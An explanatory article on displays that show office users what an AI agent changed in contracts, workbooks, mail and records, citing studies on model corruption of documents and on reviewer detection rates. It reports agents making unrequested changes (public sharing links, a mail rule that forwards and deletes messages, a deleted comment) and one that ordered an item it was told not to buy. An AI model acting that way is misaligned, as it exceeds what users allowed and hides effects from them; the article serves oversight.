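# Showing non-technical users what an AI agent changed in their documents, spreadsheets, mail and records

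## What an agent changes and how software records it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and itself changes files, messages or records. A chatbot drafts a paragraph for the user to paste in, whereas an agent given a request of a sentence or two can edit and save a contract, update the price list and then write to the customers. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as usually taking a goal, making a chain of decisions alone and returning a result. The person who made the request is still responsible for the contract and the prices, so they need a way to see what changed.

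Users have good reason to check what an agent changed. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 language models on long simulated editing jobs in 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, three leading models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had corrupted a quarter of the document content on average. Newer models have appeared since, and a single request is much shorter than 20 interactions, so the figure is not an estimate for an afternoon's office work. The errors were sparse and severe and came with no warning, and that pattern probably applies to office work better than the figure does.

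An unwanted change is one that the user did not ask for and would reverse on seeing it. An agent can make one even when it does the requested work perfectly. *Rasoi* (2026) tests a visual display of the changes that coding agents make. One software developer in the study had asked an agent to make a program "more robust", and the display showed that the agent had also removed a short sound that warned users. Many unrequested changes are harmless, such as a helper column that an agent adds to get a calculation right.

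### An office manager's request

Suppose a supplier changes its name and prices. An office manager asks an agent to make both changes wherever they are relevant and to tell the affected customers. The agent does all of this, but also does a few things the manager didn't ask for.

| Where | Changes that carry out the request | Unwanted changes |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, 12 pages | The supplier's name, 18 times | "30 days" becomes "60 days" in an unrelated clause |
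| Price workbook, 400 rows | One new formula, filled down the price column | In one row a typed number overwrites the formula |
| Email to customers, 30 messages | 29 messages to the right people | One message to the wrong person |
| Customer records, 300 | The new supplier details in each | Three records also get a new account owner, the employee responsible for that customer |
| Settings | None | Anyone with the link can now open the workbook; the mailbox has a new rule, a standing instruction that sorts, forwards or deletes incoming mail |

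The agent has made 754 changes, counting every replaced phrase, cell, message, field and setting separately, with one updated field per customer record. Eight of them, or about one in 94, are unwanted. The last two are hidden changes, meaning the ordinary view of the content does not show them. The manager could read the whole workbook and every message in the inbox without seeing either.

### The programmer's diff

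Since the 1970s, programmers have dealt with a version of this problem by using a command called diff, which compares two versions of a text file line by line. GNU, the free-software project, says its version of diff looks for runs of lines that both files share and reports the groups of differing lines between them, which it calls hunks. Programmers read the hunks instead of the whole file, usually with removed lines shown in red and added lines in green.

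Such a list is a computed diff, which software produces by comparing the state before with the state after. The software doesn't observe the editing, so it can describe the same change in different ways. GNU illustrates this with a file containing the lines a, b and c, and a second file with the same lines in reverse. If diff treats c as the common line, it reports that a and b were deleted above it and that b and a were added below it. If it treats b as the common line, it reports that a changed to c and c changed to a. Both reports are correct, but neither necessarily matches what the editor did. The reviewer can still rely on the diff to include every line that differs. A written description, in which a language model explains the changes in sentences, doesn't guarantee that coverage.

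The method works outside programming too. *Change Detection and Notification of Web Pages* (Mallawaarachchi, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2019) surveys services that save a copy of a web page, compare it with the latest version and alert the user to differences. Some let the user set how large a change must be to trigger an alert. That is sensible for a news site, but in the manager's 12-page contract it could hide the one change that matters, which is a single digit.

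Diffs are so useful to programmers because of four conditions they hardly notice: code comes in short lines, those lines are the whole program, an earlier version is nearly always on file, and the reader knows the language. Office work breaks different conditions in each kind of file.

A line-based diff program treats each paragraph of the contract as one long line. If "30" becomes "60", the program marks the entire clause as replaced, and the manager has to find the digit that changed. GNU wdiff, a companion to diff, solves this by putting each word on its own line, running ordinary diff on the two lists, and reassembling the text with markers around the deleted and inserted words. Word processors also mark edits roughly word by word.

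This fix creates another problem, because the 18 new names and the altered payment or notice period now appear as 19 marks of the same kind. *Upwelling*, a project for which the research lab Ink & Switch interviewed professional writers and editors, compares this with programming. A programmer groups related edits into a commit, with a message explaining their purpose. Word and Google Docs treated every unbroken run of inserted or deleted characters as a separate suggestion and offered no way to group them. Programmers also get a one-line count of lines added and removed, but Ink & Switch's *Diff visualizations* found no equivalent for prose.

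A spreadsheet cell displays a result, but its formula stays hidden until somebody clicks on the cell. Sabouri and colleagues point out that a program's code is separate from the running application, while in a spreadsheet the two are the same object. They gave eight people an early version of their tool that highlighted the cells each step affected, and four objected that the calculation was still hidden behind the values. They could click into cells to check, but this was impractical across a large range. Six of the eight came from computer science or electrical engineering, so it seems unlikely that an average office user would find it easier.

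Sabouri and colleagues attribute the difficulty to software showing changes in different units from those in which people understand them. In their example, a lookup formula alters 500 cells, and the user sees 500 highlights instead of one formula with an explanation. The unit of change is whatever a display presents as one change, whether a word, a clause, a cell, a formula, a message or a batch. With the smallest units, the manager's list has 754 entries. It would have 12 if the software could present the renaming, the formula, the mailing and the record update as one entry each, and the eight exceptions separately. If the software instead included the wrong recipient under "30 messages sent", the list would be shorter, but it would hide a mistake the manager needs to see.

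The price column also has a typed number in place of one formula. The number may look like any other price, and may even be correct today, but it won't update when the formula's inputs change. Comparing displayed values can miss this, whereas comparing cell contents finds 399 cells with a formula and one without.

A sent email has no earlier version, so a diff of the mailing would show all 30 emails in full, in green. One of them has the wrong address, though its text may have no errors. To notice the mistake, the manager has to compare the email with something outside it, such as the list of customers who buy from this supplier.

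A customer record is a set of fields, which business systems spread over several screens. The supplier's details might be on one screen and the account owner on another, and a manager who is checking prices has no reason to open the second. Software has to match each old record to the corresponding new one and compare them field by field, because comparing lines or words is of little use here.

In *ACE* (2026), a tool for slide decks, every slide and every object on it has a permanent identifier. The software compares the original deck with the current one and lists the items added, removed or modified. An identifier in both decks belongs to an item that survived, one only in the current deck belongs to an item the agent created, and one only in the original belongs to an item that was deleted. ACE passes the list to another model that grades the edit, but a person could read it as well.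 In a database, a customer number and a field name would serve the same purpose as the identifiers. The original is harder to obtain, because common databases hold a snapshot of the current data with little or no history, as Ink & Switch observe in a description of their own version-control work. Unless something copied the old values before the agent started, the software has nothing to compare the current data with.

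### Four kinds of record

Office software does keep some history, and its designers had human colleagues in mind. It comes in four kinds.

**Tracked changes** are edits that a document stores as marked insertions or deletions, which a reader can accept or reject. Microsoft's *Track changes in Word* describes a display with a line through deleted text, a line under added text and a colour for each author. Inside the file, Word wraps inserted text in a tag that has a revision number and can include the author's name, as Microsoft's *InsertedRun Class* shows. The file standard, as reproduced by docx4java, also covers moves and changes to the properties of paragraphs, tables, numbering and sections, and it makes the author and time optional. For a contract, tracked changes are the most informative of the four records because they keep the old and new wording where each edit was made.

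This record is also easy to lose. Word marks changes only while tracking is on, so somebody has to turn it on before the first edit. An agent that rewrites the file directly leaves marks only if its developers built it to write them. Accepting a change also removes its mark. Ink & Switch found that an accepted suggestion in Google Docs became indistinguishable from the surrounding text, so a second reviewer could not tell what the first had accepted. Users can also mistake hidden marks for removed ones. Microsoft's *Accept or reject tracked changes in Word* warns that the "No Markup" view hides the marks only temporarily, and that they reappear when the next person opens the document.

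**Version history** is a series of saved copies of a file. The user can open an old copy, compare it with another or restore it. Nobody has to mark the changes, and a copy includes edits that change tracking missed. However, ordinary users may discover the limits of version history too late. According to Microsoft's *View previous versions of Office files*, the feature works only for files stored online in OneDrive or SharePoint. Users with a personal account can retrieve the last 25 versions, while the number on a work account depends on how the organisation set up its library. Microsoft's *Restore a previous version of a file stored in OneDrive* adds that the history covers every file type, that OneDrive keeps it for 30 days and that an administrator may have turned it off.

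Version history doesn't separate individual changes. It contains two whole versions of the contract, and a person or a comparison tool has to find the differences. Restoring the older version would bring back "30 days" but also undo the 18 name changes. Sharing permissions are stored by the storage system, not in the file's text, so two versions of the workbook can be identical even though access has gone from five people to anyone.

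**An activity log** lists who did what to which item, and when. It can cover several programs and record events that leave no trace in any document. Of the four records, it is the most likely to contain the new sharing link and mail rule. It usually omits the content of a change, so the entry for the contract edit at 10:42 is the same whether the agent replaced 18 phrases or 19. In many organisations, the fuller logs are also in an administrator's console that the office manager cannot open.

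**Field history** is a business system's log of changes to a field, with the old value, new value, editor and time of each. It is close to ideal for the three reassigned customers because it shows the previous and new owners side by side. However, many systems keep it only for fields that an administrator has chosen in advance, and it adds a row for each change. If both fields are tracked, the three rows that matter are mixed in with 300 that do not.

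When an agent works through the user's own account, as it often does, all four records may list the manager as the editor. The manager then cannot filter for the agent's changes.

These records also don't label changes as unwanted. An automated test can do so when its designers know exactly what should have changed. *WordInferBench* (2026), a set of editing tasks for agents in Word, includes a check that passes a file only if a comparison finds no differences outside the target in the objects it examines. The manager's software has only a sentence about a new name and new prices to go on, so the manager has to judge which changes were unwanted, and the display has to show them what they need to do that.

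To do that with today's records, the manager would have to read 19 tracked changes (if tracking was on), compare two versions of a workbook, check the sent mail against a customer list, scroll through 303 rows of field history and ask an administrator about the rest. Few people would do this for a routine price update. The manager needs a display that makes it possible to find all eight unwanted changes in a few minutes. Alternative displays can be compared by their detection rate, which is the share of unwanted changes that reviewers find, and by how long reviewers take.

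## How often people miss an unwanted change, and how much detail helps

If the office manager finds six of the eight unwanted changes, the detection rate is 75%. A manager who rejected all 754 changes would score 100% but would then have to do the whole job by hand, so a fair test also counts false alarms, which are wanted changes that the reviewer flags. If the manager also flags 15 of the 746 wanted changes, the false alarm rate is only 2%, but 15 of the manager's 21 flags are mistaken, and few people keep flagging changes when most of their flags are mistaken.

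Time to find is the time between the display opening and the reviewer marking the change. Averaging it over the whole list can mislead, because some changes are more urgent than others. The price typed over a formula does no harm until the formula's inputs change, but the open sharing link exposes the workbook until someone notices it.

People miss an unwanted change either because they never look at it or because they see it and think it is fine. A clearer display helps them look in the right place. It helps less when somebody reads "60 days" and doesn't remember the old term, unless the display also shows the "30 days" that the agent replaced.

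### What the errors are like

How much people miss depends on what errors there are to find. The broadest evidence on those errors comes from DELEGATE-52, the set of simulated editing jobs in which Laban and colleagues found a quarter of document content corrupted. It involves no human reviewers, so it describes the damage a reviewer would face but doesn't measure how often people miss it.

Each job in DELEGATE-52 pairs an instruction with a second one that reverses it. In the accounting example, a model splits a non-profit's ledger into one file per expense category, then, in a fresh session, merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so nobody has to write a reference answer. Software breaks the original and returned documents into their parts and scores their similarity out of 100. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps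 each make up 40% of the score and the tips 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but rewriting it as 0.2 kg does not. Ten consecutive round trips make up the 20 interactions.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with a severe failure after 2 | Runs with a severe failure after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 13.7% | 49.7% |
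| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 13.9% | 55.2% |

For a single office request, the loss of 3 to 6 points after two interactions is a better guide than the 25% average loss after 20.

A severe failure is a round trip in which a model loses at least 10 points. These failures account for more than 80% of the total loss in all three models. A model completes several round trips almost perfectly, then loses 10 to 30 points in one. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 20 interactions without a severe failure in 62% of runs. A user who had seen only those runs would have good reason to stop checking and would be unprepared for a later severe failure.

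The damage also seems to get harder to see as models improve. In 38 of the fields, Laban and colleagues could count the parts of a document and so separate missing content from wrong content. Missing content made up 70% to 73% of the loss for two of the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. One wrong amount in a ledger with the right number of entries is probably harder to notice than a page missing from a contract.

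Language models are also poor judges of this damage. The researchers asked GPT 5.4 to rate how closely the returned documents matched the originals. When the two were similar in length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the detailed scores. The judges tended to overrate damaged documents that looked much like the originals.

DELEGATE-52 differs from office work in ways that could make its scores too high or too low as a guide to that work. Its documents were short, at up to about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and longer documents scored lower. In a separate test, GPT 5.4 finished with a score of 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. A model that carried out only part of an instruction also had less to reverse, which may have raised the scores. However, the models in the main experiment had no tools and had to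 write out the changed files in full at every step, so they could introduce an error in any line. An agent that changes one cell through Excel's own commands doesn't need to retype the other 399 rows.

The researchers tested four GPT models with basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. The models scored about 6 points lower on average with the tools than without them. This is a reason not to assume that tools solve the problem, but the researchers say that their set-up was not an optimised agent, and commercial office agents may do better. GPT 5.2 did worse at splitting, merging or classifying content than at manipulating short pieces of text. The manager's renaming is one of the easier kinds of job.

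The models were most reliable in Python programming, where programmers already have good diffs. It was the only field in which most of the models scored 98 or more after 20 interactions. GPT 5.2 did more damage to documents that were mostly prose than to repetitive, structured ones, so contracts and letters may be at greater risk.

These results date from April 2026, and models had been improving rapidly until then. After 20 interactions, GPT 4o scored 14.7 and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5. Models released since April 2026 probably make fewer errors, though the remaining errors may be no easier to find.

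Real office files can fail in ways that a plain-text test can't include. *WordInferBench* gives examples from failed runs but doesn't count how common each was. A Word document is a compressed archive of several files, and some agents unpacked it, edited the contents and repacked it. Even when the edit was correct, the new archive could be faulty, and Word might then reject the document or silently discard the change. Another agent had to produce a plain scatter chart but used the code for one with lines and markers.

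A diff can't list a change that was discarded. The manager would have to compare the diff with the request and notice, for example, that the contract had 17 new names instead of 18. A display can help by showing how many matches the software found before the edit and how many remain.

### When people see an error and accept it

There is much less evidence on human reviewers. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) tested InkSync, a text editor in which GPT-4 suggests edits. The editor strikes through proposed deletions, shows additions in green, and lets the writer accept or dismiss each suggestion. Laban also led the work on DELEGATE-52, but this study examined what people do with the errors.

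One of the two InkSync studies compared ways of presenting a model's suggestions, using results from 52 people who corrected and personalised emails for a fictional travel agency. The finished emails had an average of 12.8 typos, grammatical errors and informal phrases when the suggestions came as text in a chat window, and 11.6 when the same chat marked its edits in the email itself. The difference was not statistically significant. People edited faster with the marked edits and rated them easier to integrate, at 4.3 out of 5 against 3.2 for the chat text.

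Clearly marking the edits didn't keep false information out of the emails, however. Major factual errors appeared in 14.8% of emails from the versions with a conversational model, which included those with marked edits, and in 6% from the versions without one. A mark shows where the text would change, but the author still has to know whether the new text is correct, for example whether a recommended zoo has closed.

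The other study looked at this problem directly. Its 35 participants used a system that the researchers had set to alternate between ordinary suggestions and suggestions with subtle factual errors. The emails were about trips to Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia, chosen because US participants were unlikely to know them well. In one task, people saw only the marked edits. In another, edits that introduced new facts also carried a warning that the information was unverified, with a button that suggested web searches to check it.

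With the marked edits alone, people kept out 23.4% of the inaccurate edits. With the warning and the search tool, they kept out 43.5%, a statistically significant improvement, but more than half of the errors still ended up in the emails. Laban and colleagues also describe the improvement as a 44% reduction in the inaccurate edits people accepted. That overstates it, because the share accepted fell from 76.6% to 56.5%, a reduction of about a quarter.

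The order of the tasks may explain part of even that gain. The researchers randomised the order of the interfaces in the study of presentation, but their description of the study of errors lists the unsupported task first and doesn't mention swapping the two. If everybody followed that order, people reached the supported task with practice and some experience of the system's mistakes, and they might have rejected more errors even without a warning.

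The study also can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the search tool, because people received both together. It reports how many accurate edits the system suggested but not how many of those edits people rejected, so some of the improvement could come from people rejecting more suggestions of every kind.

In a final task, each person had five minutes to audit an email from one of the earlier tasks, marking each item that came from the model as verified, incorrect or uncertain. The software highlighted these items, with new information in yellow and other edits in grey. When the email's author had used the warning and search tool, author and auditor together stopped or identified 73% of the inaccurate edits. If the author had kept out 43.5%, the auditor caught about half of the rest. This estimate is rough because the researchers chose emails with at least five accepted edits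 for auditing.

A second look with the model's contributions marked therefore helped a good deal, but these auditors had instructions to check every item. The office manager has no such instruction and probably has other work to do. People spent an average of 44 seconds on each verification, and at that rate the manager's 754 changes would take more than nine hours to check.

The study dates from 2023 and used short emails and a model that is now several generations old. Current models would make fewer and different mistakes. People's willingness to accept a plausible sentence probably changes more slowly, so the result is still a useful warning about clear markup. It shouldn't be used to estimate how many altered contract terms a manager would miss, because the manager could check those against the old text without a web search.

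### Showing the work step by step

InkSync's users dealt with a few suggestions at a time, but a spreadsheet agent can fill hundreds of cells in one action. Sabouri and colleagues tested how much of such a change people want to see. The early version of their tool, PISTA, highlighted every affected cell, and the eight people who tried it found this overwhelming.

The next version put the formula in a side panel, with an explanation, the range of cells it used and the range it filled. The agent also paused between steps so that the user could question or correct each one. Very small steps felt verbose and large ones were hard to check, so PISTA combines minor operations into one step and pauses when the agent changes data or calculations, or makes a decision that affects later work.

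Sixteen people then used both PISTA and a stripped-down version, which made all its changes at once and wrote a summary. Twelve were graduate students and four were financial analysts, and most had a lot of experience with language models. Each person did one spreadsheet task with each version, in balanced order, and then explained aloud what the agent had done. The researchers counted the steps, reasons, formulas, errors and specific cells that each explanation mentioned. Explanations averaged 4.38 of these details with PISTA and 2.94 with the stripped-down version (p = 0.015, so a gap this large would be unlikely if the version made no difference).

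People therefore understood more of the agent's work, but the evidence that they caught more errors is weak. The average number of issues found per session was 2.12 with PISTA and 1.75 without it, or about 34 and 28 in total across all 16 people. Those totals include issues that PISTA itself pointed out. Participants completed 53% of the required parts of the task with PISTA and 50% without it. The researchers report no statistical test for either difference.

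The issue counts also don't give a detection rate. The researchers didn't plant errors, and the agent may have made more mistakes in one set of sessions than in the other. A participant who found two issues could have found all of them or only a small share.

Sabouri and colleagues nevertheless conclude that meaningful oversight depends on users taking part in decisions as the agent makes them, not on better review afterwards. Their participants' accounts offer some support. One noticed a formatting decision that they wouldn't have thought to check. Several said the list of assumptions that PISTA shows before starting helped them spot discrepancies they would otherwise have missed. A wrong assumption is also easier to correct before 500 cells depend on it.

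But the experiment didn't compare PISTA with a better review after the work was finished. People with the stripped-down version got a finished workbook and a written summary, without PISTA's explanations and formula panel. PISTA changed both what people saw and when they saw it, so the results don't show which mattered. A direct test would show the same panels to one group during the work and to another at the end. Until someone runs that test, the results support showing formulas and explanations more strongly than they support pausing at every step.

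The greater confidence that people reported is also a risk. One participant trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. The researchers regard the added trust as justified because people could inspect the reasoning, but those people did not find clearly more errors. Frequent pauses may also get people into the habit of approving steps without reading them.

### How well careful reviewers do

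Experiments with planted errors give a better idea of how many errors people can find when they are looking for them. For *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Raymond Panko gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Working alone, the students found 63% of the errors. They then met in groups of three and found 83%.

These students had no task other than finding errors, and individually they found 63%. An office manager who glances through a workbook before a meeting will probably find fewer. If each student had an independent 63% chance of finding each error, groups of three would have found about 95%. They found fewer, which suggests that some errors are hard for everybody to find, so sending the agent's work to two more colleagues isn't a substitute for a display that makes those errors visible.

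Panko's students had eight errors to find in one spreadsheet, but people do worse when there is rarely anything to find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of jumbled objects, much like X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They had learned to stop searching sooner because "nothing there" was nearly always the right answer.

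The manager's unwanted changes, at about one in 94, are almost as rare as the tools in the harder condition. Reading a list of edits differs from searching a picture, so the 30% doesn't carry over directly. But the incentive to give up early is similar, and it grows as agents improve. A manager who has approved 50 flawless updates has learned that checking the next one will almost certainly turn up nothing.

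The designer of a display can make unwanted changes look less rare, which a luggage screener can't do with dangerous bags. If the display groups the routine changes and so shortens the manager's list of 754 changes to 12 entries, two thirds of the entries deserve attention, and the manager has a reason to read every line.

### How much to show as one change

One reason to use larger entries is that they take less time to review. If one formula fills 500 cells and the display highlights them all, a user who spends two seconds on each needs about 17 minutes, and two seconds is hardly enough to check a price. Reading the formula and the range it fills takes well under a minute.

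The manager would need 25 minutes to check 754 entries at two seconds each. Checking 12 entries takes four minutes even at 20 seconds each, which is long enough to compare an old value with a new one.

This saving depends on the entry being true of everything it covers. If one of the 400 rows contains a typed number instead of the formula, "New price formula in 400 rows" is wrong. "New price formula in 399 rows, typed number in one" takes a second longer to read but points to the problem. Software can find such exceptions, so the user only has to decide whether the formula is right and whether the exception makes sense.

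A good working rule is to combine changes that the user would accept or reject together. If the supplier has changed its name, the manager probably wants all 18 replacements or none, so one entry can cover them. A clause that refers to an earlier agreement under the old name might be an exception. The 30 emails may share the same text, which the manager needs to read only once, but the manager has to decide on each recipient separately.

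Under this rule, the right unit to review depends on the material and the request. InkSync uses small units and PISTA uses large ones, both for good reasons. Laban and colleagues chose small edits over rewriting whole paragraphs because an author may want the restaurant suggested in one sentence but not the museum suggested in the next. They also kept some surrounding words with each edit, so that a correction from "too" to "to" would appear as part of "a trip to Paris". In PISTA, a formula's 500 results are correct or incorrect largely for the same reason, so the formula is the natural unit to review.

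Sabouri and colleagues extend their approach to other files and call the result a "semantic diff". The display would show the operation behind a set of edits before the individual differences. For a written document, they propose showing the rhetorical move, meaning what a passage is doing for the reader, rather than edits to individual characters. This works less well than showing a formula, which software can copy from the spreadsheet file. A document doesn't contain its rhetorical moves, so a person or a model has to infer them and may get them wrong.

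In a contract, a single character may matter. Somebody could easily understand and approve a short entry such as "Updated the supplier's details and tidied the payment terms" without learning that 30 days had become 60. It is safer to keep the old and new wording visible for any change that doesn't fit a repeated pattern, and to let the user open a combined entry to see each change inside it. That extra detail is useful only if people have a reason to open it. According to PISTA's usage figures, only six of the 16 participants used the display of formulas and ranges, although people in the earlier study had asked for it.

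### Testing a display with planted errors

A designer can test whether a display works by planting errors in a finished job. The designer starts with a package like the manager's, makes sure that all the agent's changes are right, and then adds several kinds of unwanted change: an altered digit, a number typed over a formula, a misdirected email and a reassigned customer. One group of ordinary users reviews the package in the existing display, and another group reviews it in the new one. The designer records what each person flags and when.

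Using identical files avoids the uncertainty in PISTA's issue counts. If each person tries both displays, half should start with the old one and half with the new one, and each person needs a different package the second time. Reviewers shouldn't know how many errors there are, and some packages should have none, so that the test also produces a realistic count of false alarms. The results should list each kind of error separately, because a display that reveals every altered digit but no misdirected emails could still have a good average.

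Such a test needs more people than designers may expect. For two detection rates, p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of independent judgements needed for each display is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 reflects two common standards, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of reporting one when the displays are equally good. Telling InkSync's rates of 23.4% and 43.5% apart takes about 83 planted errors per display. Smaller improvements take many more, about 338 per display to tell a detection rate of 63% from one of 73%.

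Those figures assume that the judgements are independent, as if a different person made each one. But one reviewer might judge eight errors, and a careful person will tend to do well on all of them. If the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.2, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.4. Each display then needs about 200 judgements instead of 83, which means 25 reviewers instead of 11. With only 11, a designer could easily mistake the effect of a few careful reviewers for the effect of a better design.

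Testing with rare errors requires even more reviewing. If only one package in ten contains an unwanted change, a reviewer has to check ten packages, on average, to have one chance of catching an error. Most test designers will plant errors more often than that. They can still learn which display is better, but detection rates will probably be higher than in an office where people expect to find nothing wrong.

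## Changes that the ordinary view does not show

A test with planted errors works because the designer knows every change in the package. In a real job, the software has to find the changes itself, and if it compares only the files, it will miss the manager's open link and mail rule.

The manager can't rely on a notification either, because notifications are often about other people's changes. According to Google's *Manage your notifications*, Sheets notifies users of other people's changes to their spreadsheet but not of their own. If an agent works through the manager's account, its changes count as the manager's.

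That arrangement is fairly common. In a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 31% of organisations let agents operate under a person's identity, and 68% couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's. Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the figures may be too high.

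### Completing the list

A complete list needs two records. Comparing the settings before and after the job reveals side effects, but not a link that the agent opened to everyone and closed ten minutes later. A log of the agent's commands includes the temporary link but may miss the side effects. The developer of an agent could combine the two as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, the software saves the settings of everything the agent has permission to change. For files, these include the name, folder, owner and list of people with access. For a mail account, they include rules, forwarding addresses, delegates and calendar sharing. The software also copies each file before the agent edits it.
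2. During the job, it logs each command that the agent gives, with the time and the item affected.
3. When the agent finishes, it reads the same settings and files again and compares them with the saved ones.
4. It matches the differences to the commands. A difference with no matching command is either a side effect or somebody else's edit. A command with no matching difference may have failed, or the agent may have reversed it later.
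5. It works out what each new setting means in practice, for example by counting the people who can open a file through its folder.
6. It stores the user's request with the finished list.

Step 4 depends on the agent's own log because other logs may not distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. In Google's *Drive log events*, for example, the "actor" is the email address of the user who performed the action, and this address is the same for the manager and for an agent in the manager's account.

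An example by Luitel (2026) in *Fortune* shows the reason for step 6. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. Similarly, a storage service could log the manager's new link correctly, but the log would not show that the request never mentioned sharing.

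When the software doesn't have permission to read a setting, the display should include a line such as "Mail rules not checked". If the line were missing, the manager would assume that nothing had changed.

### Access, ownership and location

A link that works for anyone is the most serious access change in the manager's package. Stanford University IT's *Is Your Google Drive Sharing More Than You Realize?* warns that people can open such a file without logging in and can forward the link or post it online, and that search engines may find it. It also warns that people often share a file this way for a temporary need and never switch it back. An agent could do the same with the price workbook, perhaps to show 30 customers the new prices.

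To find the change in OneDrive, the manager would right-click the workbook, choose Details and look under "Has Access", as Microsoft explains. This works only if the manager already suspects that file, because Microsoft's *See files you shared in OneDrive* says that users can manage access to only one item at a time. Google Drive has a similar panel. Stanford's guide also shows Drive users how to search for every file open to anyone with the link, but the results would mix the file the agent just shared with files shared years ago.

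Some software notifies users of such changes. OneDrive can email owners when someone creates or changes an anonymous link to their file, but administrators can turn this off, and Microsoft's guidance doesn't specify whether owners get the email when the link comes from their own account. Google Drive's notification settings, as Google described them in 2024, covered newly shared files, mentions in comments and requests for access, but not changes in who can open the user's own files. The University of Michigan tells its staff that Google files carry a badge if they belong to, or are open to, someone outside the university. The badge is a useful reminder, but a file already shared with one customer may look much the same after the agent opens it to everyone.

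The manager needs a line like this one:

> Anyone with the link can now open Prices.xlsx; before, 5 people could.

It includes the old state and describes people instead of settings. If the link also allows editing, the line should say "open and change".

Access can also change when nobody touches the sharing settings. According to Google's *Stop, limit, or change sharing*, files in a shared Drive folder inherit the folder's permissions, so an agent that moves a file may expose it to everyone who can open the new folder. The message "Prices.xlsx moved to Customer Files" is accurate but omits the change in access. A better message is "Prices.xlsx is now in Customer Files, where 42 more people can open it."

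If an agent removes someone from a file that they can also reach through its folder, Google may change their access to the whole folder. The line shown to the user would then be "Ana can no longer open any of the 60 files in Purchasing", even though the agent's command was for only one file.

Drive and OneDrive both record when a file is moved or renamed. In Drive, the user selects a file, clicks the information button and opens the Activity list, which also covers sharing, according to Google's *Check activity & file versions*. Microsoft describes OneDrive's details pane as a list of all activity on a file, including renaming, moving, sharing and deleting. If the user hasn't selected a file, the pane summarises the last 30 days of activity across the whole drive. A rename needs its own line when something depends on the old name, for example "Prices.xlsx is now Prices 2026.xlsx; two workbooks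 that use its figures may stop updating."

A change of owner matters because the owner of a Drive file can stop its editors from sharing it. The file's availability may also depend on the owner's account. At Stanford, Drive files become unavailable 180 days after the owner's account is suspended. The user can find the owner in the same Details panel as the access list. A suitable line for telling the user about the change would be "Sam now owns the supplier list and can stop you from sharing it."

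### Hidden parts of documents and workbooks

The Document Inspector in Microsoft Office, under File > Info > Check for Issues, finds hidden content. Microsoft designed it for cleaning files before sharing them. In Word it finds comments, document properties and text formatted as hidden. In Excel it also finds hidden rows, columns and worksheets.

The Inspector doesn't show what has changed, however. If a workbook has three hidden sheets, the manager can't tell whether the agent hid one of them this morning. The Inspector also misses white text on a white background, which a comparison of the file's stored text would find. The "Remove All" button next to the results can also do harm. Removing hidden rows can alter the workbook's calculations, and Undo may not bring the rows back, so Microsoft recommends inspecting a copy.

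The manager would have to look for the less visible changes in several menus, and Excel's list of recent changes omits some of them. In the examples below, the display shows these changes so the manager doesn't have to look for them.

| Hidden change | Where the user would look today | Line in the display |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden rows, columns or sheets | Document Inspector, or gaps in the row numbers | "29 rows of Prices.xlsx are now hidden; the total still includes them." |
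| A named range, which is a name that formulas use for a block of cells | Formulas > Name Manager | "Totals based on PriceList now leave out the last 50 products." |
| A validation rule, which limits what people can type into a cell | Data > Data Validation, after selecting the cells | "The discount column now accepts any number; before, it accepted 0% to 20%." |
| Document properties, such as title and author | File > Info | "People who receive Contract.docx can now see Dana Reyes listed as its author; before, it was you." |

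Changes to named ranges are especially easy to miss. If the agent shortens the range named PriceList, a formula that adds it up gives a different result, but the text of the formula stays the same. Even software that compares every formula would miss this unless it also compared the definitions of the names.

When Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, changes a paragraph in Word, it may also delete a comment attached to that paragraph, according to Microsoft's page *Edit with Copilot in Word* as of September 2026. Copilot's edits appear as tracked changes if tracking is on, but the page doesn't say that deleted comments are marked.

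Suppose a colleague had attached the comment "Legal agreed 30 days, please don't change" to that clause in the manager's contract. The edit that produced "60 days" could then also delete the comment that would have alerted the manager to the mistake. OneDrive's details pane wouldn't help, because it leaves out comments made on Office files since September 2020. The display should show the lost comment in full beside the edit, with a button to restore it:

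> This edit also deleted Priya's comment: "Legal agreed 30 days, please don't change."

This problem may be temporary. Hendrich (2026), in *Copilot in Word*, announced that Copilot could add, answer and manage comments, and that the new features would preserve a document's collaboration history. Microsoft (2026) scheduled their general release for June and July. It is unclear from either announcement whether an edit can still delete a comment. A later version of Microsoft's help page, *Edit content and rewrite*, has no list of limitations, so users can't tell from it whether Microsoft has fixed the problem. Comparing the comments before and after each job would reveal any that were deleted.

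### Mail and calendars

Suppose a new rule in the manager's mailbox forwards every message containing "price list" to the supplier and deletes the manager's copy. The agent may have created the rule so that the supplier could answer customers' questions about the new prices. The manager's inbox looks normal because nothing in it shows that messages are missing.

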